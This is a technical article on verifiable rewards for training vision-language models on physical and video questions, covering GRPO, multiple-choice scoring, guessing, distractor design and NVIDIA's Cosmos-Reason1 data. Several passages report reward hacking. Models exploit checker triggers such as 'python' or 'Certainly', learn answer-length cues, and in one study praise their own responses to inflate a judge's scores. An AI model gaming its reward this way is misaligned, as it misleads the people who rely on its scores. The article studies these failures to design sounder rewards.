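# Automatically checkable rewards for physical and visual reasoning: multiple-choice questions, video puzzles and their weaknesses

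## What a verifiable reward is, and why physical questions are hard to check

A verifiable reward is a training score that a fixed rule computes by comparing a model's answer with a known correct one. Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve language models' reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check an answer. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to apply the method to physical and visual questions, such as what happens in a video, where an object is, or what a robot arm should do next. No short program can decide whether a free-form description of a video is correct, so these groups have mostly changed the questions into forms that a rule can mark.

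The models they train are vision-language models, language models that also take images or video as input. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words, which it handles as lists of numbers) and writes by predicting one token after another. To handle images, developers add a second network, the vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these into the same form as text tokens, and the language model processes everything as one sequence. *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of two such models for physical scenes, reports that the larger one takes at most 32 frames per video, at no more than two frames per second, with 256 tokens per frame. Anything that happens between those frames is missing from the model's input.

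### Imitation and reward

Developers often adapt a model to a task in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate given answers or worked solutions by raising the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote. After some thousands of examples, the model's output resembles the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that SFT can teach whatever a person can demonstrate, but not tasks where a person can only judge the result. SFT usually comes first so that the model's responses are well-formed enough to grade. Without it, the search agent in the guide produced none that were.

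Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) carries over better to new problems. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to experiments on synthetic tasks by Chu and colleagues in 2025, and points out that the SFT data in those experiments contained no long worked reasoning. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that RL generalized better when they trained a small vision-language model on jigsaw puzzles and tested it on four other sets of visual questions. With written-out reasoning, RL raised the average score from 57.6% to 60.9%, while SFT raised it only to 57.8%.

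But the comparison depends heavily on how much data each method gets. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many correct responses as reinforcement learning had used, and SFT generalised much better than before. When they matched the total number of sampled responses, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning. They tested language models, not vision-language models, so the jigsaw result still stands, but the general claim that reinforcement learning generalises and SFT memorises looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

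In reinforcement learning, the score can come from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaced that model with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows the two familiar cases, mathematics and programming. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a marked box. A rule compares the boxed answer with the stored correct answer and gives an accuracy reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on prepared test cases. To test a sorting function, it might supply jumbled lists and compare the output with the sorted versions.

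DeepSeek added a format reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task.

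### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy question almost every response earns it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore has the model answer the same question several times and compares the responses with each other. The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Each response gets an "advantage":

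$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. To keep the model from changing too fast, training limits how much one update can gain from shifting a probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

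NVIDIA's team sampled nine responses per question. If three of the nine are correct, the mean reward is 3/9, or 0.333, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 6)/9, or 0.471. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.333)/0.471 = +1.41, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.333)/0.471 = −0.71. If only one is correct, it gets +2.83 and each wrong one gets −0.35, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

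Now suppose all nine are correct. Every reward equals the mean, the spread is zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the group contributes no signal from the reward. The same happens when all nine are wrong: the model has failed nine times, but no response is better than another, so there is nothing to move towards. (A format reward complicates this a little. If only some of the nine wrong responses use the tags properly, their rewards differ and training goes ahead, but all it teaches is the tags.)

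Such zero-variance groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if the model solves a question with probability $p$, all $G$ responses are right or all are wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For nine responses, that is 0.4% on a question the model solves half the time and 63% on one it solves 5% of the time. From the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. Larger groups help only up to a point, because 11% of the problems were solved in either all or none of their 64 recorded attempts.

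*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case. Under one prompt, a one-billion-parameter model answered 0.08% of school mathematics problems correctly, so a group of eight answers had a 99.4% chance of being entirely wrong, and a run of 6,400 groups would have yielded about 40 useful ones. A prompt with three examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups were useful. Questions for this kind of training, whether about algebra or videos, need to be ones the model answers correctly only some of the time.

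### Why "what will the robot do next?" resists a rule

In one possible video question, a robot arm reaches towards a watering can beside a plant, and the task is to predict what the robot will do next. If the answer key holds "grab the watering can", a plain text comparison rejects "pick up the can", which is just as good. Even in mathematics, rules can reject a correct answer because it is written differently, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers recognise 86 to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. The rate would probably be even lower for free answers about a video.

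Loosening the rule creates the opposite error, where wrong answers earn the reward. If every response containing "watering can" is accepted, so is "knock over the watering can", and training reinforces whatever the rule accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly rewarded the trigger "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

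A bigger problem than wording is that more than one next action can be sensible. The arm might grab the can or first push a pot out of the way, but the recording shows only one of these, so an answer key taken from it marks the other wrong. Actions can also be described at different levels of detail. In *Cosmos-Reason1*'s example, watering a plant consists of grabbing, moving and pouring the can, and each of those steps breaks down into movements such as "move left" or "tilt down". Descriptions at all of these levels can be true of the next second of video, so NVIDIA's team had to sort actions into a hierarchy before it could ask about one level at a time.

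Unlike a well-posed mathematics problem, a video clip also often lacks information needed to determine the answer. The gripper can hide the object it holds, and at two frames per second a quick slip can fall between frames.

One response is to keep the free-form answers and have another language model mark them. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses a fixed protocol in which the judge must identify the type of answer, extract its content, restate the reference answer and only then compare the two. This should make the marks more consistent, but the judge is still a model and can make errors. Some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. In one test on mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

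The alternatives that keep a fixed rule all narrow the question, most simply by making it multiple choice. NVIDIA's team found that open-ended answers to physical questions "complicate reward assignment" and rewrote its questions to have one correct option, so checking an answer only requires matching a letter. The difficulty shifts to writing the options, because exactly one must be right, and a model can also score by guessing.

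A program can also generate the answer key from the data. It can cut a picture into patches and shuffle them, where the task is to recover the original order, or play a clip backward, where the task is to identify the direction. Because the program made the change, the correct answer is on record and nobody has to label anything. Simulators can record events in the same way. In one of NVIDIA's sets, a camera circles a simulated table while objects pass out of view, and the software deletes some of them while they are hidden, so there is a record of whether something vanished.

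When the answer is a quantity, a rule can measure how close the model came. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists overlap thresholds as an example of verifiable rewards. The model marks a region of an image, and the rule computes how much of it overlaps with the correct region. This allows partial credit, as does the jigsaw reward of Wang and colleagues, which is the share of pieces in the right place.

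A pretext task is one whose answer key comes from unlabelled data, for example by shuffling or reversing it. Pretext tasks come from computer vision and predate today's large language models. Wang and colleagues trace the jigsaw version to Doersch and colleagues in 2015 and to Noroozi and Favaro in 2016, who trained image networks on shuffled patches and then retrained them to classify images or detect objects. The researchers wanted the image features that a network has to develop to solve the puzzles, not the solutions themselves. People who use puzzles as rewards hope for a similar benefit.

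### A right answer is not right reasoning

All these rules check only the answer, not how the model reached it. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same GRPO advantage to every token of a response, including the reasoning. In the example with nine responses, every token of a correct response gets +1.41, so any false sentence about the scene in that response also becomes more likely.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), the experimenters began the reasoning of a model, SpaceR, with a false statement that the yellow apples in a picture were at the top. The model concluded that the apples were at the top, but then chose "bottom right", which was correct. An accuracy reward would have given this response full credit. The false statement was artificial, but Wang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in ordinary training on jigsaw puzzles. As answers grew more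 accurate, the written reasoning agreed with them less and less, as judged by another model, GPT-4.1.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning affects its answers to text puzzles. They cut the reasoning short at each point and recorded how far the probability of the final answer shifted. If it hardly shifts, the model had in effect settled on the answer before it began to reason. RLVR improved accuracy, but on 19 of 40 tasks the reasoning came to matter less for the answer. It reliably came to matter more only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where the reasoning ended up uninformative and had little effect on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so some of this is harmless because those tasks may not need written reasoning.

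Yu and colleagues repaired much of the damage, either with a little SFT on good worked solutions beforehand or with two extra rewards, one for reasoning that influences the answer and one for reasoning that is enough to reach it. Neither reward tests whether the steps are true, so reasoning that misdescribes a video but leads clearly to the right letter could earn both.

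## How a multiple-choice answer becomes a reward

One driving question in *Cosmos-Reason1* shows a car on a narrow two-way street and asks what it will most likely do next: turn right (A), turn left (B), change to the right lane (C) or change to the left lane (D). The model receives the video, question and options in a single prompt, then writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. When NVIDIA's team trains on questions of this form, a program compares the text between the answer tags with the letter in the answer key. The model earns an accuracy reward if they match and a format reward if a regular expression (a search pattern for text) finds both pairs of tags. GRPO then trains the model using the sum of the two rewards. *Video-STR* (2025), a training method for questions about where and when things happen in a video, scores multiple-choice answers in nearly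 the same way.

If the accuracy and format rewards have equal weight, as in DeepSeek-R1, a correctly formatted response with the wrong letter scores 1, and so does a response with the right letter but no tags around its reasoning, so GRPO treats them as equally good. *EVA* (2026), which trains a model to search a video for useful frames, gives only 0.05 for format, and only when the model has called a tool and still answered wrongly. A wrong answer therefore scores slightly higher after a search than after a guess. But a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, so this bonus alone would do little to discourage guessing.

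### When the parser gets it wrong

Exact string matching can reject a correct answer because of its form. If the key is "D", it rejects "D.", "(D)" and "change to the left lane". A looser parser can strip punctuation and accept the wording of the option, but it can also accept wrong answers. For example, a parser that takes the first capital letter it finds would read "A left turn" as option A, which is the right turn.

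Failures like these are common in mathematics, where answers are longer. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on one mathematics test by up to 10 points. In one checker's configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have handled. Single letters should be much easier to extract, but responses to the same question tend to fail together, which matters for GRPO. If all nine responses fail because they end in "D.", the model learns nothing about the video from them. If only some do, the model learns to drop the full stop. Length can have a similar effect, because NVIDIA's team cuts responses off at 6,144 tokens, and a response cut off during the reasoning has no answer to extract.

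After reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's model rejected all four options in the ambiguous driving question and answered "none". That answer could never have earned the accuracy reward during training, because every training question had exactly one correct option. The team presents it as a sign that the model had learned to evaluate the choices carefully, but any added caution would have been a side effect of the training.

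NVIDIA's team also shuffles the options each time a question comes up. Its training run drew 128 questions at each of 500 steps, or 64,000 in total, spread equally over nine data sources. Some sources held only 200 questions, so each of those came up about 35 times. With a fixed order, the model could have memorised that the answer for one kitchen clip is C. Shuffling prevents this, although the model can still memorise the wording of the correct option.

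The correct answers also have to be balanced, so that a model can't profit from always guessing the most common one. If B were correct 40% of the time, a model that always answered B would earn the reward 40% of the time without watching anything. Shuffling the options spreads the correct answers over the letters, but the content of the answers has to be balanced too. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of the yes-or-no questions, the model can learn to pick "yes" whichever letter it appears under.

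### What guessing costs

A perfect parser still rewards lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share $q$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $n$ options on the rest, its expected score is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{n}$$

For $q = 0.2$, this gives 60% with two options, 40% with four and 28% with ten. Lucky guesses make up 67%, 50% and 29% of the rewarded answers, respectively.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate knowledge from a score. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, used two-option versions of questions that often had more options originally. Restoring the original options lowered chance from 50% to 25%, and the average accuracy of models that write out their answers fell from 74.9% to 56.5%. The first score corresponds to knowing about 50% of the answers and the second to about 42%. If knowledge had stayed at 50%, the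 score would still have dropped to about 62%, so guessing alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall. Dual encoders, which measure how well a text fits an image, fell from 50.6% to 24.1%, which is chance level both times.

This arithmetic assumes that the model guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses correctly half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as answers the model knew.

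In GRPO, lucky guesses can keep multiple-choice questions in training even when they are too hard for the model. A free-form question that is far too hard drops out of training because all nine responses in its group fail. With four options, nine blind guesses all miss only 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), so the other 92.5% of groups contain at least one correct response. In a group with two correct responses, each gets an advantage of +1.87 and each incorrect one gets −0.53, so training reinforces whatever reasoning the lucky responses contained. With ten options, 39% of such groups have no correct response and drop out, compared with almost none with two options.

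If the guesses are blind, most of this cancels out. A response that describes the traffic correctly and one that invents a pedestrian are equally likely to choose the right letter, so over many questions neither kind of reasoning gains an advantage. The remaining noise wastes computation and makes learning less steady.

The effect of a cue that the model can learn builds up over training instead of cancelling out. Suppose the correct option is the longest one in 40% of four-option questions. Always choosing the longest option then earns an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing at random. Responses that use the cue get higher rewards in batch after batch, so training keeps pushing the model towards comparing the lengths of options instead of watching the video.

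### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction for checkers in general. They call an error random if its chance of occurring depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

For random errors, they use a simple measure of how much signal survives:

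$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

If J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. It drifts if J is zero and learns the wrong thing if J is negative. The learning signal scales exactly with J only if GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Whether a right answer with flawed reasoning counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wants to reward. If it does count, blind guessing among n options has a false positive rate of 1/n. With a reliable parser, J is then 0.5 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten, so going from four options to ten strengthens the signal by only a fifth.

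Some models can learn despite a lot of random noise in their rewards. In one experiment in the review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped 30%. Errors in individual responses seem to do more damage than errors that affect whole groups of responses. In another experiment, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lucky guesses affect individual responses, so they are probably the more harmful kind of noise.

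Systematic errors can be much worse, but only if exploiting them raises the model's reward enough. In the arithmetic tasks where the trigger "python" ruined the model, wrongly rewarding the opener "Certainly" made it stall at solving 64.3% of problems, about 21 points below training with a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model never exploited it, because the advantage was too small. The model could earn most of the reward in arithmetic by solving the problems, but on a hard video question it may do little better than chance. A cue that works 40% of the time could then be worth exploiting.

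Attempts to reward visual reasoning more directly can add new systematic errors. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters under various reward designs. Rewards that used keywords as a sign of visual evidence could introduce new shortcuts, while rewards based on the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking.

### More options or better ones

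Adding options makes a correct guess less likely, but Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that the quality of the distractors matters more than their number. All their experiments used text-only questions.

They start from what they call a spurious reward, which a model gets when it picks the right option after flawed reasoning. They write the probability that flawed reasoning ends at the right option as

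$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of blind guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason, for instance because the distractors are obviously wrong. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term, $\lambda/n$, while better distractors shrink $s$. As an invented example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.6. With four options, a model that reasons badly gets the reward 42.5% of the time. Using ten options lowers this to 35%, while keeping four options and halving $s$ lowers it to 27.5%.

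To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version with GRPO and tested every trained model on every version. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies in percent.

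| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 72.15 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 71.17 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 67.68 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

The number of training options makes little difference to the average score across all five tests. Llama's averages range from 63.06% to 66.06% and Qwen's from 57.22% to 59.20%, and the best results come from six and four options, not ten. Matching the number of options in training to the number in the test matters more. Qwen loses 9 points on two-option questions when trained on ten options, and Llama loses 6 points on ten-option questions when trained on two.

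Guo and colleagues conclude from standardised scores that training with too many answer options is generally better than training with too few, though this depends on the model. In raw points, Qwen lost more from too many options than from too few. The problem also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on two-option questions raised its score on two-option tests from 81.88% to 86.13%, but its score on ten-option tests rose only from 62.63% to 62.92%.

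Part of the explanation may be that the models learn to favor certain letters. After two-option training, both models picked A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly over all ten letters. After ten-option training, their choices were nearly even. So some of what looks like better reasoning after multiple-choice training is adaptation to the format. A model trained on two-option video questions should lose some accuracy on four-option ones for this reason alone. Training on a mixture of option counts did about as well on average as the best single count, so it is a sensible default when the test format is unknown.

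Guo and colleagues also had each model write its own extra distractors to turn two-option questions back into ten-option ones. Training on these questions raised Qwen's score on the ten-option test from 46.66% to 50.71%, slightly above its score after training on the original ten options. Llama's score rose from 52.44% to 56.12% but stayed below the 58.61% it reached with the original distractors. Distractors written by a much larger model worked about equally well, so the gain seems to come more from the format than from a stronger model's knowledge.

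### Weak and strong distractors

Guo and colleagues measured a distractor's strength by having a model answer each question eight times and calculating the share of its wrong answers that were that distractor. They then trained models on two-option versions of the questions, keeping the weakest distractor, the strongest or a random one, and tested them on ten-option questions.

Llama reached 49.36% and Qwen 39.87% with the weakest distractors, and 52.44% and 46.66% with random ones. With the strongest distractors, as measured on the model itself, they reached 53.22% and 46.98%. Compared with random distractors, the weakest lowered scores by about 3 and 7 points, while the strongest raised them by less than one point. Guo and colleagues call distractor strength "critical". Their results support avoiding weak distractors, but give little reason to seek out the strongest ones for two-option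 questions.

The training records suggest why weak distractors make training less effective. The share of questions that the model answered correctly in every attempt rose quickly, and such questions stop contributing to GRPO. The model's responses also became shorter. A distractor's strength also depends on the model answering the question. Distractors that had fooled DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, worked slightly worse than random ones for both Llama and Qwen.

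Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a procedure, Iterative Distractor Curation. It leaves the question and the correct answer alone and works on the distractors as follows:

1. The model that is about to be trained answers the question several times. Distractors that it never picks count as ineffective.
2. Another language model proposes replacements, and the procedure keeps those that the first model picks at least once.
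3. When every place holds an effective distractor, the procedure tries to replace the weakest one, and accepts a new candidate only if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
4. After seven rounds, it selects the version with the most effective distractors and, among those, the one that the model answers correctly least often.

In one question about a heart patient, which the model had always answered correctly, the final distractors were three other heart murmurs, described in the same style as the right one. A very good distractor may turn out to be correct. In a check of 5,000 questions, the generating model proposed an equivalent of the right answer for 222, such as "Vitamin B1" for "Thiamine", so the procedure uses a language model to check for equivalent answers. The process took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

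Averaged over five medical tests, the procedure raised Qwen2-7B's score from 39.39% before any reinforcement learning to 42.62%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.63% to 51.90%. Ordinary RLVR on the original questions already reached 40.89% and 49.45%, so the better distractors account for 1.73 and 2.45 points of the gains. Three repeated runs confirm that the procedure's own scores are stable, but they don't establish its margin over ordinary RLVR, because the averages given for ordinary RLVR, 39.33% and 48.59%, nearly match the untrained models' scores instead. On law questions, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 71.05% with the procedure and 68.32% with ordinary RLVR over three runs, a difference of about three questions on a test of roughly 100.

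The team also estimated the rate of spurious rewards directly by having DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning and people verify its judgments. Going from two options to ten cut the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%, and replacing weak distractors with curated ones cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. The reductions were similar, but Qwen's average accuracy was almost the same after two-option and ten-option training (58.86% and 58.75%), and Llama's rose by less than 3 points. This is roughly what we would expect if extra options mainly remove blind guesses, which are noise, while weak distractors teach the model a habit.

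### What carries over to images and video

There is less evidence for visual questions. *HumanVQA* shows that option counts affect visual scores, but it tested finished models and did not train any on different counts. *RRS-10K* (2026), a test on satellite and aerial images, uses an image-text model to rank possible options by how well they fit the picture, then selects distractors that are hard to eliminate but still distinguishable from the right answer. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) uses a language model to write three distractors for each answer in its training questions. They must match the answer's grammatical form and approximate length, which would remove the longest-option cue, and they cannot be "none of the above" or "cannot be determined". The team then samples the model's answers to estimate how hard each question is. By this estimate, 33.8% of the 20,400 training examples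 were easy and 25.1% were very hard.

Guo and colleagues' measure of strength would be simple to apply to video, since it only requires counting a model's wrong answers. Checking that a distractor is wrong would be harder. A language model can detect from the text that "Vitamin B1" and "Thiamine" are synonyms, but whether "push the pot aside" is also a sensible next step for the robot arm depends on the scene. This is one reason NVIDIA's team selected the distractors for its non-binary robot questions partly by hand, which kept those sets small.

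*EVA* keeps the options but tries to make lucky guesses less likely to earn the reward. A copy of the original model acts as judge and receives the question and the last frames EVA retrieved, so the reward depends on whether EVA found the right part of the video. The judge can presumably still guess the letter, but EVA can no longer earn the reward just by guessing it.

### Rewriting the questions as open-ended

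Other developers avoid the options. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the reinforcement learning of a model that handles text and images. It also removed any other question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. A four-option question would have had little chance of passing this filter, since eight random guesses would all be wrong only about 10% of the time. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) kept the questions but converted them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form.

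Removing the options makes questions harder. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) deleted the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.10% to 62.90% and Qwen3-235B from 69.33% to 55.58%. In one example, Qwen had worked backward from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and reached a wrong answer. Producing an answer is harder than recognising one, so some drop was inevitable and these figures overstate the role of shortcuts.

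*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that models' scores fell by 12 to 39 points when they had to compute an answer with code instead of choosing it. It also found that multiple-choice options can hide faulty answer keys. Removing questions with faulty keys raised the scores for computed answers by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. Models had often picked the listed answer even though it was wrong, which would earn a reward in training.

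Whether conversion improves training is less clear. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results by leaving out multiple-choice data and using a strong language model as the checker. Training on open-ended mathematical answers also improved scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In Guo and colleagues' medical experiments, three ways of converting the questions gave Qwen 40.36% to 40.89%, no better than the 40.89% from the original questions. Llama gained 1.0 to 1.5 points from conversion, but curated distractors helped both models more. But four of the five medical tests were multiple choice, which puts a model trained on open-ended questions at a disadvantage. On the fifth, a short-answer test, Llama did slightly better with conversion than with curated distractors. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, and both suggest that part of the benefit comes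 from training on questions in the same format as the test.

Converting a multiple-choice question to a free-form one removes the distractors, which penalise specific misconceptions, and it does not work for questions such as "Which of the following is true?". Free-form answers are also harder to check. Kimi's developers trained a reward model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. ByteDance gave a language model the question, the reference and the response, and had it answer yes or no to whether the response matched. The team compared this judge with a version that reasons before deciding, using 456 hand-labelled cases picked because the simpler judge was unreliable on them. The simpler judge was right 82.7% of the time and the reasoning judge 99.3%. On training examples, both were above 98%. The reasoning judge uses a lot of computing power, and its accuracy was measured on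 mostly mathematical questions, where equivalence is well defined.

Converting physical questions to open-ended form brings back the ambiguity that led NVIDIA's team to use options. *EVA* marks open-ended answers about video with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "grab the watering can", *EVA*'s average of three ROUGE scores is 0.33 for "pick up the can" and 0.63 for "knock over the watering can", so the wrong answer gets almost twice the reward of the right one.

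A language-model judge would probably handle this example, but models can learn to exploit the judge. In early runs of *Vero* (2026), a training method for visual reasoning, the model praised its own responses to raise its scores. Strict instructions to the judge to penalise such remarks stopped this. Open-ended tasks were still useful, because training without them made the model worse at ordinary conversation about images. Adding captioning and instruction-following tasks, scored by a language model, raised this ability above its starting level.

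*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice ones. The model must pick the better of two responses, so a rule can check for A or B. Training then needs no judge, but a blind guess is right half the time.

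## Questions written or labelled by people

A multiple-choice reward needs questions with reliable answer keys, and the most direct source is people who watch the videos. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 is the main example. NVIDIA first outlined what its models should know. The outline covers physical common sense, divided into space, time and other physics, and embodied reasoning, which means judging what a robot, a person or a car can do, should do or will do next.

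The first stage of training was SFT on worked answers to questions about videos. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much of the reasoning in those answers. It can't process images, so the team gave it written descriptions of the videos, then edited its output to read as if it had watched them. The second stage was GRPO with the letter-matching reward, on 30,304 questions. Programs generated 24,079 of these from shuffled patches, reversed clips and simulated scenes. People wrote or labelled the remaining fifth: 5,133 questions on physical common sense and 1,092 on robots, people at work and driving.

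### Writing questions from scratch

NVIDIA's *How Do You Teach an AI Model to Reason?* describes how the company's annotators watch real footage, such as chickens in a coop or cars on a country road, and write questions with four options each. One question asks which hand a person uses to cut spaghetti. Analysts then check each question and answer, and project leads review them again before the researchers receive them.

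A fixed rule works well for grading the spaghetti question because the clip shows the answer and nobody would dispute it. But most people would guess the right hand without watching the clip, which shows how hard it is to write a question that requires watching.

The same article mentions hundreds of thousands of such "data units", far more than the 5,133 common-sense questions used in Cosmos-Reason1's reinforcement learning. The larger figure probably includes data for other models or other stages of training.

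### From an action label to a question

NVIDIA's team built the 1,092 embodied questions from existing recordings. BridgeData V2 shows a robot arm doing household tasks, AgiBot shows two-armed humanoid robots, and HoloAssist shows people handling objects while wearing a headset camera. RoboVQA already consists of questions and answers about tasks that robots and people perform. The driving clips are NVIDIA's own.

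Many of these recordings come with a stated goal and a label for each action. Suppose the goal is "clear the table", and the robot puts a cup in the sink and then picks up a plate. To make a question, the team would end the clip when the cup reaches the sink, state the goal in the prompt and ask for the most likely next action. The next label, "pick up the plate", becomes the correct option. The wrong options should be things the robot could plausibly do in this kitchen, such as "wipe the table" or "turn on the tap". A person then checks that only one option is defensible.

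This question would probably fail the check, because a robot clearing a table might well wipe it next. A distractor that fits the goal closely is more likely to be a second right answer. Replacing "wipe the table" with "open the oven" solves the problem but makes the question easier.

Datasets can also differ in how finely they label actions. One may label the transfer of a plate as a single action, while another labels the reach, the grasp and the lift separately. NVIDIA's hierarchy of actions lets the team keep all the answer options at one level, but someone still has to decide which level a label belongs to and whether the clip ends at the right moment for that level. The "next" action may take half a second at one level and half a minute at another.

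This manual work limits the number of questions much more than a shortage of video does. AgiBot supplied 200 of the questions for reinforcement learning, while NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) lists 239,400 recorded AgiBot episodes covering 338 tasks for a later family of models. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a robot has finished its task, take less work to write because nobody has to come up with wrong answers, but they are also easier to guess.

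### Small sets, repeated many times

The nine data sources differed widely in size but had equal shares of the training run, about 7,100 draws each. *Cosmos-Reason1* doesn't list how often each question came up, but dividing a source's draws by its number of questions gives the average.

| Source | Questions | Average number of times each came up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 5,133 | 1.4 |
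| RoboVQA | 252 | 28 |
| BridgeData V2 | 240 | 30 |
| AgiBot, HoloAssist, driving | 200 each | 36 |
| Three generated sources | 24,079 in total | 0.9 |

The embodied questions make up 3.6% of the collection but received five ninths of the training. The model generated nine responses each time a question was used, which adds up to about 320 responses for every question in the smallest sets.

Equal sampling keeps the generated puzzles from outnumbering the robot questions during training, but it repeats the small sets, which the model may then memorise. Shuffling the options only partly prevents this. GRPO limits the risk, because a question that the model always answers correctly gives no training signal. Some of the repeats were therefore probably wasted, and their share would have grown as the model learned the small sets.

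### What reinforcement learning added

NVIDIA reports how reinforcement learning affected the seven-billion-parameter model. The table also includes the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which NVIDIA started from. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Change in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 47.4 | 54.3 | 56.2 | +1.9 |
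| BridgeData V2 | 38.0 | 58.8 | 73.5 | +14.7 |
| RoboVQA | 82.5 | 83.8 | 86.8 | +3.0 |
| AgiBot | 40.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 | +4.8 |
| HoloAssist | 50.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 | −3.0 |
| Driving | 36.0 | 55.6 | 67.0 | +11.4 |
| RoboFail | 57.6 | 60.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |
| Average | 50.3 | 60.7 | 65.7 | +5.0 |

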